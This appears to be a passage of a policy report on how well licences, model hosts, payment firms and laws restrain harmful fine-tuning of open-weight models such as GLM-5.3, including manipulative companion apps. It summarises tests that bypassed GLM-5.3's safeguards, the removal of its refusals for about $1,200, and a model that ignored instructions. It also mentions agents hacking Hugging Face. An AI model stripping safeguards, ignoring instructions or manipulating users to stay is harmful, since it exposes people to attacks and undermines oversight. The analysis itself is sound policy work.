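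A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no Chinese developer before Z.ai that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

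People who download the weights get only the trained refusals, so the two weeks may have improved the hosted version more than the downloadable one.

The delay also gave defenders a head start. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. According to a WIRED article reposted by traeai, Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to look for vulnerabilities in code. It is unclear how many flaws the partners found and fixed during the two weeks. Even when a flaw can be found in hours, getting the repair onto millions of computers often takes much longer than two weeks.

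### The release and its licence

The delay lasted 11 to 14 days, depending on the source. noze's *GLM-5.3* says that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, while KIberblick gives 28 August.

According to noze, Hugging Face had recorded 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, by 2 September. These figures don't give the number of users, because one person or program can download a file many times. But if Z.ai had found a serious problem in the first week, it would have been too late to recall the model.

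The licence did little to support the technical protections. noze describes it as almost identical to the MIT licence, with explicit permission to fine-tune the model and make derivatives. It adds one condition. Companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. Flash has an ordinary MIT licence.

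Z.ai thus chose to check the companies it could most easily identify and that had the most to lose. A large cloud company would probably comply, and a review might improve how it monitors customers. But a small business could sell access to a version without refusals while staying far below the revenue threshold. Someone who altered GLM-5.3 and published the result would apparently not break the licence, so Z.ai would have no obvious contract claim against them.

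### Testing the protections

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests of the model, which also examined the model's safeguards.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They conclude that Z.ai released the model without meaningful protection against misuse, but acknowledge that its abilities can also help people defend their systems.

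*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 50 tests for each variant of each technique. Some techniques required control that a hosted provider does not give its customers, so part of the difference between GLM-5.3 and Claude came from the access users had rather than from better safety training. That supports Anthropic's case for keeping control of a model, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic trains models to refuse more reliably than Z.ai does.

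The researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove its refusals. According to Vonk, this took about $4,400 of computing, and the researchers estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did as well as before on science questions. A cost of $1,200 might discourage a hobbyist, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

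Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to models whose weights it does not release, and gains if customers or governments distrust open-weight rivals. Vonk notes this interest but also that Anthropic's concern may be sincere. Anthropic does not mention Z.ai's two-week delay in its post. The finding about safeguards is still plausible because it is consistent with the academic experiments on other open-weight models and with the altered copies that soon appeared.

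Other organisations' tests also support the claim that GLM-5.3 was capable enough for the safeguards to matter. The security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model completed three at least once, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. The table lists these results with the figures from Anthropic and CAISI that Vonk reports. ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

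| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench: attempts that produced a complete attack | 50 of 410 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| CAISI | ExploitBench: best of three attempts, with credit for partial success | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Irregular | Attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Highest Irregular had recorded for an openly available model |

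GLM-5.3 nearly matches a leading US model in Anthropic's results (first row) and falls well behind in CAISI's (next two rows), but the two used different scoring rules and compared it with different models. Anthropic chose Mythos Preview, which it had announced about four months before GLM-5.3, while CAISI used the best US score. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models overall, which is consistent with its nearly matching Mythos Preview.

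That gap seems to have changed little since the previous release. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a somewhat larger gap from an index by the research group Epoch AI. By either estimate, keeping a model's weights private delays wide access to similar abilities by only months, unless other developers also withhold theirs. Z.ai's own delay added at most two weeks.

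### The altered copies

People published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, according to Vonk. Most people can't run the full model at home because it needs data-centre hardware, but they can pay someone else to run it. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, through a web browser or a programming interface. Its co-founder says that this helps defenders imitate attackers, but the service also helps anyone who could not have altered or run the model themselves.

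Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October the company removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader said the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

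Hugging Face also left up models from other uploaders. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and that they had tested it by having it produce ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

This may be because Hugging Face acts mainly on complaints and had not reviewed the other pages. The policy is also hard to apply because it depends on what someone designed a model to do, and some people remove refusals for lawful reasons. If the site judges purpose from the title and description, an uploader can comply by rewriting the page without changing the weights.

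Andy Arditi, whose research made some of these alterations possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about them. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, was more critical. He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that distributing already altered models to everyone created a further risk.

Woodward thinks removing every altered version of GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face might still stop people who would download a ready-made model but would not pay for the computing to alter one. Removing just one while similar versions remain has very little effect even on them, since they can find a substitute on the site in a few minutes.

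To enforce the policy more consistently, a site could compare the weights of new uploads with those of models it has removed, which would catch exact and compressed copies under new names. It could also require human review of any derivative that its maker advertises for attacks. Both measures would cost money and produce mistakes, and some uploaders would move to other sites, but it would be harder to put the same model back under a more cautious title.

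### San Francisco and the "nudify" sites

A public authority can act against a harmful product whatever the model's licence allows. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, brought a civil suit, *People v. Sol Ecom*, against the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. The city said that the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, and that they used open-source image generators adapted to make pornography.

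The city sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers act against businesses that break other laws. It accused the operators of breaking state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children. It did not have to prove that anyone owned the model's weights, that the operators had accepted a licence or that the city itself had lost money, which would be the weakest points in a lawsuit by a developer.

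One defendant, the American company Briver, settled in June 2025. It agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent court order against running such sites. The city said that ten of the sites had by then gone offline or become unavailable in California. Other defendants were harder to reach, as they included companies in Estonia and the UK and people the city had not yet identified.

The suit achieved more than any developer has in the cases involving downloaded models, but its success was partial. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so $100,000 is the maximum for only 40 violations. A site with many paying customers might treat that as a business cost. The court order is probably more valuable, because Briver could face further penalties if it returned to the trade. However, a site that blocks visitors from California can go on harming people elsewhere, and the suit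 did not remove the adapted models from circulation.

The city also had a relatively clear rule to enforce. A fake nude image of a real person, made without consent, is much easier to identify than emotional manipulation by a chatbot. A prosecutor bringing a similar case against a companion app would need a law that covered its conduct and evidence that the app had broken it.

### Why some actions worked better

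Developers had the most control when users depended on their servers. OpenAI could end Project December's use of GPT-3 because Rohrer needed its servers for every reply. Meta and Z.ai could not cut off downloaded copies in this way. Hugging Face could remove a convenient source of GPT-4chan by restricting access to its own pages, but it could not remove copies already on people's computers.

When nobody could cut off access, enforcement worked better against an identifiable company with something to lose. Cursor had customers and a reputation to protect, and Briver had money and a business within a US court's jurisdiction. The Chinese military researchers were also identifiable, but they had little to fear from Meta. Anonymous uploaders who lose a page may open another account.

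Companion apps fall between these examples. A successful app has a brand, paying users and often investors, so it could lose a lot if a model developer publicly accused it of manipulation. It may also depend on an app store or payment company that can withdraw its services. But the developer has to find out which model the app runs, and the app may have started from a model whose licence permits the behaviour. A small company can also close an app and relaunch it under another name, though it would lose its existing customers.

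No developer in these cases detected and stopped emotionally manipulative fine-tuning. Project December is the closest in subject, but OpenAI acted over missing controls, and the service used prompts rather than fine-tuning. The other cases concern hate speech, military use, credit for a model, hacking and sexual images, all of which are easier for an outsider to recognise than a companion model that has learned to make people reluctant to leave.

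Publicised cases are also a biased sample. Hosts probably close many accounts without announcing it, and developers may settle disputes through private letters, so restrictions could work more often than news reports suggest. They could also fail more often, because reporters cannot write about a privately tuned model that nobody has identified. Without records of both the unannounced suspensions and the undetected breaches, nobody can calculate how often enforcement succeeds.

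## Market evidence on substitutes, costs and distribution

Nobody knows how often developers succeed in enforcing their terms. But a fine-tuner deciding whether to break those terms also considers how good the alternatives are and what they cost, and markets provide some evidence on both.

### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a company wants to build a manipulative companion. It can start from a restricted model, whose terms forbid this, or from the best model whose terms don't. As a rough illustration, the restriction deters the company from using the restricted model only if

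*pF* + *c* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches and penalises the company, and *F* is what the penalty would cost, including lost business. Removing the restricted model's safeguards costs an extra *c*. *A* is the extra profit the company expects from using the restricted model instead of the unrestricted one. The figures below are invented.

| | Small anonymous app | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
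| Chance of a penalty (*p*) | 1% | 20% |
| Cost of the penalty (*F*) | $20,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Expected penalty (*pF*) | $200 | $4,000,000 |
| Cost of removing safeguards (*c*) | $100 | $50,000 |
| Total (*pF* + *c*) | $300 | $4,050,000 |
| Advantage of the restricted model (*A*) | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Does the restriction deter it? | No | Yes |

The small app is hard to find and has little to lose, so it uses the restricted model. The large firm avoids the model but would use it if the chance of a penalty fell below 4.75%.

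A firm that avoids the restricted model can still build the companion. Suppose the large firm would earn $10 million from a companion based on the unrestricted model. The restricted model would bring in $11 million, less $4.05 million in expected costs, leaving $6.95 million. The firm therefore chooses the unrestricted model, and its users still get a manipulative companion. Stopping the product would require making it unprofitable on the unrestricted model too, which the restricted model's developer cannot do.

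When the advantage *A* is small, deterrence is easy but achieves almost nothing. If the small app's advantage were only $200, the same $300 would deter it, but its users would hardly notice the difference. A larger *A* means that switching hurts the product more, but it also gives the company more reason to break the terms.

The model leaves out companies that obey rules on principle, as Klyman expects most to do, and companies that never see the terms because of licence drift. For a manipulative companion, *c* may be close to zero, since the maker can often leave the AI model's refusals in place.

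### How good the substitutes are

Leading open-weight models match the scores of the best closed models two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. That lag matters to a company that a host has turned away. To assess a licence, we should instead compare open-weight models that have use restrictions with those that don't, and the restricted models seem to have little or no advantage.

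Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's summer figures, reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. In five of those months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion. More than 80% of the Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*.

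GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Both models' licences place conditions on large businesses but contain few restrictions on how the models are used. Meta's Muse Spark Open may have raised the capability available under more restrictive licences in October, but Meta claims only that it is the most capable *US* open-weight model.

Programming tests are a poor guide to whether a model makes an engaging companion. The experiments on persuasion and attachment are more relevant, and they used Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, which are now well behind the best models. If models that old can hold a lonely user's attention, a companion maker gains even less from the newest restricted model than the programming scores suggest.

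### Which models people build on

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, the American models 723 million and the European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for most of the Chinese total.

| Model family | Downloads of tracked models | Another measure of use |
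|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942 million by March 2026 | 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 |
| Llama | 476 million by March 2026 | 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 128 million by January 2026 | 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters |
| Mistral | 124 million by January 2026 | 57% of new derivatives at its peak in December 2023 |
| GLM | 7.9 million for one version of GLM-5 by May 2026 | GLM-5 had 20 times the downloads of a typical top-ten rival at 30 days |

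The last entry compares GLM-5 with the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Researchers also favour Qwen. It made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices in scientific papers that used a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Download counts are a crude measure of how much a model is used, because Hugging Face counts any request for a model file. A program that fetches a small model for every automated test can add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million people adds one. Lambert and Brand's derivative counts are somewhat better evidence of fine-tuning, because they leave out compressed copies and models with five or fewer downloads.

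Other counts of Qwen's derivatives differ by a factor of two. Constellation Research cites 151,448 from Hugging Face's summer report, with 180 to 210 added each day. That pace fits the autumn report's figure of more than 170,000. But Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. Alibaba may have counted models on other sites, or models several generations removed from the original.

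Most new fine-tuning starts from a model family whose main licence forbids no uses, but this doesn't show that fine-tuners were trying to escape restrictions. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, when Meta's use policy already applied to it, and fell as Qwen released better models in more sizes. Fine-tuners seem to choose models for quality and convenience, which is what the model predicts if they think a penalty is very unlikely.

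Data on uncensored models support this reading. If licence restrictions worried the people who remove refusals, they should prefer permissively licensed Chinese models even more strongly than ordinary fine-tuners do. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives the Chinese share of new uncensored repositories as 1% in early 2024, 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and between 43% and 51% in each quarter since. Lambert and Brand put China's share of all new derivatives at 70% by February 2026. The two counts treat compressed copies differently, so the gap between them may not be real, but they show no sign that people who remove refusals have a stronger preference for permissively licensed models.

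### What tuning and serving cost

The computing for a harmful fine-tune is cheap. Anthropic estimates that even stripping the refusals from GLM-5.3 would cost an experienced team only about $1,200. A companion company probably spends much more on collecting good conversations and paying staff, but it would have those expenses with any model.

Running the model for customers is a continuing expense. Hugging Face's autumn report listed GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens of output and Claude Fable 5 at $50. A companion app that sends 10,000 users 100 replies each per day, at 100 tokens per reply, would generate 100 million tokens a day. That output would cost $440 a day with GLM-5.2 and $5,000 with Fable 5, or $13,200 and $150,000 over 30 days. The real bills would be higher, because the app also pays for the conversation history it sends with each message.

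Few companion makers would buy the most expensive closed model, though. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 costs $5 per million output tokens, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. At that price, the same app would pay $500 a day, only $60 more than with GLM-5.2. A fine-tuned model can also cost more to host than the standard version, because the provider can't share it among as many customers.

A closed model with strict terms can therefore compete on price for this kind of product. A company that still chooses open weights may want to control the model's behaviour, keep its users' conversations private, or protect itself against losing access to the model.

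The extra cost of removing safeguards looks small compared with these bills. Removing them from GLM-5.3 would cost the app's company a one-time sum equal to about three days of serving at GLM-5.2's price. Tamper-resistance methods would have to raise that cost many times over to affect a firm with a few thousand paying users.

### When Anthropic switched off Fable 5

Customers can lose access to a hosted model within days of its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign access, citing concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the approach but did not want to screen customers by nationality, so it switched the model off worldwide on 12 June. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the model was still unavailable on 23 June.

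Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown. Its founder, Tang Jie, called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed to the new model's openness. Shen reports that developers and businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American technology. Z.ai's shares rose, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thought investors had immediately seen the opportunity Anthropic had created.

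A rise in the share price reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show how many customers moved. Usage data from that summer are consistent with customers moving but don't prove that they did. In July, the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, all came from Chinese companies, including Z.ai. Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. On Vercel, a platform for web developers, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June.

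Use of Chinese models was already growing fast before the shutdown. They had 72.7% of the traffic to leading open-weight models on OpenRouter in January, up from 2.8% about 14 months earlier. Cost was another reason to switch, since about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, according to UBS analysts cited by 龙. Isolating the effect of the shutdown would require tracking individual customers who used Fable 5 on 11 June to see what they used in July and whether they came back.

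The episode is still relevant to how well hosted restrictions work, because a host's power to cut off access also worries customers who have done nothing wrong. If a companion company moved to GLM-5.2 for reliability, its former host could no longer monitor how it used the model. If the company later trained the model to discourage users from leaving, Anthropic could not stop it by closing its account.

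### The dispute over marginal risk

If good substitutes already exist, releasing one more open-weight model may add little harm. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made comparison with substitutes central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as web search. An analyst should also consider existing defences and how easily people could adapt them.

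Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not measured marginal risk. In two examples, they judged it low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake intimate images. The judgement on software flaws is now out of date, given what GLM-5.3 can do, but the method still applies.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that open weights let companies, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training every model from scratch, and keep a few firms from leading alone. He also expects openness to strengthen cybersecurity, and an incident from July supports that claim. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because its questions set off the security filters of closed models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's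 GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours more caution. Those on the cautious side worry mainly about the misuse of models that nobody can recall. Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety builds up. The executives of Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

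Judging each release by its marginal risk can overlook how small increases accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned when they tested gpt-oss. If ten successive releases each made an attacker 5% more capable than the one before, the attacker would be 63% more capable after the tenth, though no single release looked alarming. Defenders also improve over the same period, so this total alone is a poor measure of the resulting harm.

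The two camps would probably make different predictions about attacks. If openness adds little risk, investigators should find that most attackers used closed models, older open models or no AI at all. If the cautious side is right, attacks by people with little skill should rise in the months after a strong open release, before closed models would have allowed the same thing. The comparison should also count, as a benefit of openness, the flaws that defenders found and fixed with open models.

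A useful study of AI companions would follow companies that a host had suspended for manipulation. If most quickly relaunched on open weights with the same behaviour and kept their users, open models would be undoing much of the hosts' control, but open weights would add little if most companies just wrote a new prompt for another closed model. Project December and Replika both continued after leaving OpenAI's model, but two cases from years ago are too little evidence to show what most companies would do.

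### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

A fine-tuned model needs some way to reach users, and several kinds of company can refuse to help. Model-sharing sites can remove files, and they can focus their monitoring on a small share of pages, since 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. But an AI companion company needs to download a base model only once and never has to upload its fine-tuned version.

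Inference hosts such as Fireworks AI have more control over the largest models, because few small firms own the hardware to run them. A host can read the system prompt and test the tuned model if its contract allows. A company can avoid this control by running a smaller model itself, since many of these need only a single graphics card. Lambert and Brand found that models below 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of the downloads they tracked.

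App store reviewers can see the finished product, including its notifications and subscription screens, so they could check what happens when a user says goodbye to a companion app. They don't need to know which model the app uses or the model's licence terms. A company whose app is removed from a store can still offer the companion through a website, although it would probably lose customers who only look for apps on their phones.

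Payment firms can also influence websites, because subscription businesses depend on them every month. They cannot inspect a model, however. The clearest test of their influence on fine-tuned models is in image generation.

### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai is a site where people share image-generating models and pictures made with them. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Many of its models are LoRAs that reproduce a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", uploaded by 2,804 people and downloaded almost 15 million times in total.

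Civitai also let users pay others to do the fine-tuning. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, called bounties, from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for tools, mainly LoRAs, that make a model produce content it was not trained to generate. At least 43% included adult example images, and 323 were for depictions of real people. Some of those 323 requests were sexually explicit, which the site's rules already prohibited.

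In 2025, payment companies began to demand changes from Civitai. The site banned several categories of content, including incest and self-harm, and stopped users from earning money with the likenesses of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes. This did not satisfy its card processor, which withdrew on 22 May, a day earlier than planned. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that they could soon pay with cryptocurrency or bank transfers.

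The same day, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images depicting real people, including harmless ones. *Policy Update* (2025) says the site had to do this within the week to continue talks with specialist payment firms. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe, so pressure from the card processor may not fully explain the ban. Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

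Within weeks, payment firms brought about a change that covered tens of thousands of fine-tuned models. No developer had achieved anything similar with a licence. But users had time to prepare, and they organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

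That is about one-seventh of the number *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted. The comparison is rough, since the categories differ and people may have saved other copies privately. Still, the ban probably reduced casual use. Someone who had browsed Civitai for a celebrity's face now had to know where the archive was, and could no longer commission a new model on Civitai.

In October 2025, Civitai relaunched Civitai Green as a separate site with card payments and no adult images, while promising that the main site would stay "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). The payment firms had changed what Civitai sold to card customers and ended its trade in real people's likenesses, but adult image generation continued on the main site with a different virtual currency.

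A manipulative companion app would be harder for a payment firm to recognise. Pictures of celebrities are easy to spot, and sexual content already worries card companies, but an app that keeps people talking a little longer may have satisfied customers and few refund requests. Payment firms might respond to complaints about subscriptions that are hard to cancel, but that would address only part of the problem. These firms are also not accountable to voters, and Civitai's ban covered harmless portraits as well as abusive ones.

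### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site that received Civitai's banned models, for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the sale changes little for now. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" or harm rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

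Huang promises that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. He lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve. The announcement includes no commitment to enforce developers' licences or to remove altered models more consistently.

Nvidia has incentives both for and against strict moderation. People who fine-tune and run open models buy or rent a great deal of Nvidia hardware, so strict moderation could reduce its sales. The antitrust inquiry may also make it reluctant to remove rivals' models, since even a justified removal could look like an attack on a competitor. But Nvidia is a much larger and more prominent target for lawsuits and regulators than Hugging Face is today, and it can easily afford reviewers.

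Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would probably weaken the kind of pressure from payment processors that worked on Civitai. A small site that depends on card payments has to take a processor's threat to leave seriously, but Nvidia earns its money from chips and could run Hugging Face without card revenue. Cloud companies and large business customers might have more influence over Nvidia.

If Nvidia wanted stricter rules, it could add licence warnings and checks on re-uploaded files. More than 18 million people use the site, so even small obstacles would affect many of them. Some uploaders would move elsewhere, and a company that had downloaded Qwen before the rules changed could keep fine-tuning it.

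## Laws that reinforce or replace developers' terms

Qwen3's license doesn't restrict how a company uses the model, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but a legislature can still make some uses illegal. Lawmakers have tried three approaches: requiring developers to pass certain duties on to their licensees, regulating the company that fine-tunes the model or sells the product, and holding the original developer responsible. Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private terms, but few of the statutes passed so far protect adults from manipulative AI companions.

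### California's rule for licensees

The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires developers of AI systems that make images, video or audio to embed a "latent disclosure" in the output, a hidden mark that software can read and that gives the developer's name, the system and version, and the time of creation. The Act doesn't cover text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so it could apply to an AI companion that sends voice messages or selfies, but not to one that sends only text.

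The original version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* required developers to bind licensees by contract to keep the marking feature. If a developer learned that a licensee had disabled the feature, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A developer that broke the Act faced a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. If a licensee kept using the system after losing its licence, public lawyers could seek only an injunction and their legal costs.

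Lawmakers replaced this procedure after eight weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new one, which came into force on 30 September with the bill SB 1000. The developer must tell licensees about their duties under the Act. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, including any copies or modified versions, and to report what it did. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the developer must report the licensee to the state's Attorney General.

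### How withdrawal works on a downloaded model

Suppose developer A releases an image model under Apache 2.0, and developer B publishes a version that leaves out the hidden marks. The original Act would have required A to revoke B's licence, even though Apache 2.0 describes itself as irrevocable. SB 1000 lets A send B a notice instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an official analysis of a June draft, gives compatibility with common licensing practices as one reason for the change.

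Neither a revocation nor a notice changes the files on B's computer. If the marking is a separate step in the software that runs the model, B can remove it by deleting some code. If B ignores the notice, A can only report B, but the report gives the state B's name and a documented violation, and the state can act on these without relying on A's copyright or contract.

The procedure starts only when the developer knows about the change, and the developer has no duty to monitor or investigate. A developer that never checks therefore has less work to do. An uploader who uses a false name also may not be identifiable. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the June draft left developers to police their customers, and asked for rules that bound licensees directly. That would make sense for open-weight models, since developers can't see what licensees do on their own computers any better than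 the state can.

SB 1000 may already partly do this. The Act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. If fine-tuning counts as producing a system, B has to comply whether or not A sends a notice.

From 1 January 2027, the Act will bar model-sharing sites from knowingly offering systems that lack the marks. A California Legislature analysis of the 2025 amendment defines these sites as ones that let Californians download source code or weights, which would include Hugging Face. Because the ban applies only to sites that know the marks are missing, they have some reason not to test what they host. The penalty for sites is also unclear. According to the legislative analysis, violators would face the Act's existing penalties, but Morgan Lewis'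 list of businesses subject to the $5,000 penalty doesn't include model-sharing sites.

Lawmakers could in principle use the same procedure for a ban on manipulation. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission already expects providers of general-purpose AI systems to exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use. A developer can check a picture for a missing mark in seconds, but it has no such check for an AI companion that makes people reluctant to leave. Without a duty to investigate, it would therefore rarely know enough to send a notice.

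### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The manipulation clause in Inkling's use policy closely resembles this ban, but a public authority can fine a company for breaking the law even if the company never accepted the policy.

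A small company might fine-tune an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to discourage users from leaving, then sell it as a companion to adults in the EU. The company couldn't rely on the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems, which doesn't cover prohibited practices. Arguing that it only wanted loyal customers wouldn't by itself be a defence either, because an effect on users' decisions can be enough.

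Harm would be the hardest part to prove. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply to a farewell kept people chatting for 82 extra seconds, which is too little to count as significant harm. A regulator would need to find users who had lost sleep, work or friendships over months, and show that the companion's replies had contributed. Many of the heaviest users were probably lonely beforehand, so the company would argue that loneliness had led them to the app.

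Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness might count as a social situation, but the Act's own examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, so a court could easily read the phrase more narrowly. This ban also applies only if the harm is significant.

For large companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. An app company with a turnover of €500,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €35,000, which it might well accept if the tactic keeps enough subscribers.

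The EU's newest ban avoids most of these difficulties. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, as the European Commission announced that month. An investigator can test an app by uploading a photograph, without showing that anyone's decision was impaired. The ban is too recent for its effects to be known. Like the San Francisco suit against similar websites, it leaves adapted image models in circulation.

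### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider

The AI Act places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can take on these duties, but only if the change is very large. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model.

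A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes during training. If the company's 8-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The company is below the threshold by a factor of about 1.7 million.

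Almost no company that makes a companion app will come near the threshold, and crossing it would mostly add paperwork. The company is still the provider of its own app, so the ban on manipulation applies no matter how little computing power it used.

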